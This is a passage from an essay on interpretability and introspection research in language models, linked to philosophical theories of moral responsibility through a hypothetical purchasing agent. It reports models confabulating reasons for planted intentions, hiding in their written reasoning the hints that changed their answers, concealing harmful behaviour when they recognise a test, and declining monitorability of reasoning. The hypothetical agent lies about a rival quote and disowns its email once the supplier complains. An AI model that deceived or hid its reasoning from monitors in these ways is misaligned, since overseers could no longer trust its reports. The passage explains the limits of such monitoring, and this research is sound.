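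The record consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, so researchers can't read the agent's beliefs or wants directly from it. They have to work out what the numbers stand for. For example, they can record a model's internal state when someone asks it to talk about bread, then subtract the average state for requests about other things. The difference is a pattern associated with bread. They can look for this pattern in other conversations, or add it to the model's state and see whether its behaviour changes.

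Researchers can find out what information a model has available and what effects that information has. This makes one part of the other minds problem easier to solve for machines than for people. But researchers can't tell in the same way whether the model feels anything.

### Planting an intention

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses such patterns to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own states. Anthropic first published the results in October 2025. In one experiment, the model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind. The researcher replaces its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asks whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. The model usually says it was an accident.

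Lindsey then repeated the experiment but added the bread pattern to the model's internal state while it read the sentence, before the word appeared. The model said more often that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The written conversation was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared.

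The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Planting the matching word reduced denials more than planting an unrelated word, so the effect wasn't just due to tampering. Planting the matching word after the forced reply had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the planted pattern had overwritten what it was reading. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the model's layers, its successive processing steps. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other models showed it more weakly.

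An action that an agent owns differs from one that merely passed through it. Suppose a software fault pastes a false quote into an email an agent is writing. If the agent can compare the quote with what it had been about to write, it has a basis for treating the quote as foreign. Some models seem to make a simple comparison like this. But this is a very modest sort of ownership, roughly the difference between a word someone meant to say and a slip of the tongue. Frankfurt thinks an unwilling addict acts against his own will even though he means to take the drug.

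The same result is a reason not to rely on what a model says about itself. The researcher planted the intention in this experiment, yet the model claimed it as its own and explained it, in one example with confidence. If a hacker planted the idea of a rival offer in the purchasing agent, the agent might say afterwards that it had meant what it said. Its answer would depend on a state inside it, but we couldn't tell from the answer who had put that state there. Sally, whose values the psychologists replaced overnight, would also say that the killing was her own idea.

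People also give bad explanations of their behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason. They still chose the stockings, so an action can be the agent's own even if the agent's explanation of it is false, but an investigator should check the explanation against other evidence.

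### Noticing that something is wrong

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researcher told the model that half the trials would include a planted "thought", and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the planted thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. To count as a success, the model had to report noticing a thought before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own writing. None of Anthropic's publicly released models falsely reported a thought in 100 trials without one. Planting a thought also didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

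However, the model failed in most trials. In one, when the word "ocean" was planted, it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The planted word was affecting what the model wrote, but the model didn't report this.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. They found that these models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the planted concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things.

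In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) questioned what the models in Lindsey's trials were detecting. In those trials, a model's internal state was unusual only when someone had altered it, so a model could pass by detecting only that its state was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the internal state alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Two of the models that had passed the original test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported a planted thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text manipulated me" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't show that a model can introspect, but they don't claim that language models are incapable of introspection. They couldn't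 test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Their objection has less force against the experiment with forced words. If the model had only detected something odd, it should have reacted to an unrelated planted word much as it did to the matching one. But detecting the match needn't involve any thought about an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model may simply check how likely the word was, given its earlier predictions. Singh and colleagues would want evidence of a state that represents another of the model's states, and Lindsey accepts that the experiments don't show this directly.

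Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal states. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. Testimony in general can fail in the same way. The purchasing agent's answer adds no information if the supplier's lawyer could have worked it out from the log.

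Training might improve models' reports about their internal states. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect planted patterns with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and to identify 71.2 per cent of concepts they hadn't seen in training, without false alarms. The paper itself found that detection improved by about 50 per cent after researchers removed the internal patterns behind a model's refusals, so ordinary tests may underestimate what models can report. But a model that reliably detects a planted concept such as "ocean" may still be unable to explain why it lied about a price. Its explanation would also be harder to check, because researchers didn't plant the reason.

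### Did you write this?

An investigator might more simply ask the purchasing agent whether it wrote the false quote. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer such questions. The researchers took trivial preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as liking indie games better than blockbusters, and inserted text arguing the opposite as if the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written.

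The model often returned to its usual preference without saying that anyone had tampered with the conversation. Its behaviour and its reports did not match in 32 to 40 per cent of trials. Inserting a passage in the wrong style mainly made the model more likely to disown the passage, while inserting an opinion the model didn't share mainly made it move away from that opinion.

When Wang and colleagues tested longer, more realistic records, the models' accuracy depended heavily on the kind of record. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own work from other models' in programming tasks but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. In the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to label successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled almost everything as not its own, including most of its own successful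 work. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software added by accident also changed the models' answers. If the purchasing agent had the same bias towards success, it might identify the email as its own while the discount stood and deny this once the supplier complained.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a kind of self-recognition that can be measured without asking the model. They measured a model's certainty by how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next fragments of text. Llama-3.1-70B was more certain when it continued its own answers than when it continued other models' answers to the same questions. The version trained only to predict text, and not as an assistant, showed no such difference.

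Part of the explanation is that a model assigns a higher probability to its own text than to inserted text. The models could also report that somebody had inserted text, but a different internal mechanism produced those reports. A model could therefore treat a sentence as its own while it continues writing, then deny having written it when asked. If ownership depends on how an agent treats its actions, how the model continues writing seems more important than its later denial.

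### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR relied on such reasoning to work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. If the purchasing agent's reasoning contained a sentence about inventing a competitor to get the price down, an investigator would have good evidence of a plan.

The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

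The experimenters also trained a model in settings where a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to use the hints almost every time, but in most of these settings it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. The experimenters knew what had changed the answers because they had added the hints themselves, but someone who read only the reasoning would usually have missed the cause.

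In the same year, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, Gizmodo reports. Written reasoning has since become less useful for monitoring at least one leading model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in monitorability, or how well someone reading the reasoning can tell what the model is doing.

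In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI says its findings about evading monitoring come largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. It also says Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The decline therefore doesn't show that Astra usually hides its motives. But if the purchasing agent ran on Astra, an investigator should rely less on innocent-looking reasoning to clear it.

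### Words the model might have said

Researchers can also look for thoughts that a model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding the words that a model is ready to say at a given moment, even if it never says them. For each layer ℓ of the model, they calculate

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

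Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the model's internal state at that layer for one fragment of text, *t*, and *h*<sub>final,t′</sub> is its state at the last layer for the same fragment or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the earlier state affects the final one, and *J* is the average of this effect over a thousand texts. Multiplying a recorded state by *J*, then applying the step that normally turns final states into words, gives a ranked list of the words that such a state tends to make the model say, at that point or later in the text.

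When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high in their internal measurements before the model answered "Soccer". After they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

They also divided the patterns for various concepts into a part that the method could express in words and a remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a concept's pattern. When they swapped that part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. A model can therefore report on a small part of what goes on inside it, and most of the processing behind a lie could fall outside that part.

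The method has picked up signs of intentions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared as a model recognised that it was being tested. Removing those patterns sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This could help identify an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

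The words still need interpretation. If "fake" appeared just before the purchasing agent wrote its email, it might refer to the quote, or to a suspicion that the supplier wasn't real. An engineer could check whether the word also appeared when the agent wrote honest emails to the same supplier. If so, the word probably didn't refer to the quote.

### What a measured goal would establish

Suppose engineers found a state inside the purchasing agent that tracks how far the price is above what the roaster wants to pay, and the agent bluffs more when they artificially increase this state. Suppose they also found a simple self-model that represents the agent's tendency to bluff and affects whether it bluffs again.

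On Dennett's view, the first finding would add little. The agent already counts as wanting low prices because assuming that it does predicts its behavior, even if engineers had found no single state that corresponded to the want. The self-model would matter more. Dennett thinks responsibility requires the ability to question and change one's own desires, and conduct is weakest as evidence of this ability. If the agent represented its drive for low prices, weighed it against a reason to be honest and acted differently as a result, engineers might be able to trace each step, though a self-model that only predicted the next bluff wouldn't be enough.

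Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible for an action only if the mechanism behind it would have responded to other reasons. A behavioural test can show that the agent stops bluffing when the supplier is close to bankruptcy, but not whether the same mechanism produced its behaviour in both cases. Perhaps the word "bankruptcy" triggers a separate habit of caution. Engineers could start to find out by comparing the internal records.

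Gurnee and colleagues offer an example of a moral consideration at work inside a model. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared among those the model was ready to say. Removing the internal patterns for these words largely reversed the improvement, which suggests that the patterns helped produce it. This doesn't show that the model grasped why honesty matters, which would require testing whether the patterns respond to the right facts. Such a test still wouldn't show that the model had taken responsibility for how it decides, which is Fischer and Ravizza's other condition.

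Finding a goal or a self-model would not be enough for those who think moral agency requires consciousness. Véliz could say that engineers had found an item on the agent's list and its numerical weight. At most, the findings would show something like access consciousness, since the information is available for reasoning and control. Lindsey points out that some theories of consciousness require a system to represent its own mental states, while others that emphasise biology may treat this as irrelevant. Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the work of Gurnee and colleagues does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

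Better instruments may not show whether a language model feels anything. Neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with experience largely by asking people what they saw or felt. A language model's reports are in doubt because it learned to talk about experience from people who had it. Researchers can check whether its reports match its internal states, but they would need an independent way to tell which of those states, if any, it feels.

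Measurements can't show which of these theories is right, because each theory determines which measurements matter. Dennett and Véliz could agree on every number inside the purchasing agent and on what each number did, and still disagree about whether the agent could be to blame.

Measurements of people could still give us reason to doubt a theory of responsibility. Suppose a theory required every responsible choice to pass through a conscious review of one's desires, and neuroscientists found that most human choices never do. Most people would then reject the theory rather than stop holding one another responsible. But they would be relying on a moral conviction that human beings are responsible as well as on the neuroscientists' findings, and people have no equally firm conviction about automated purchasing agents.
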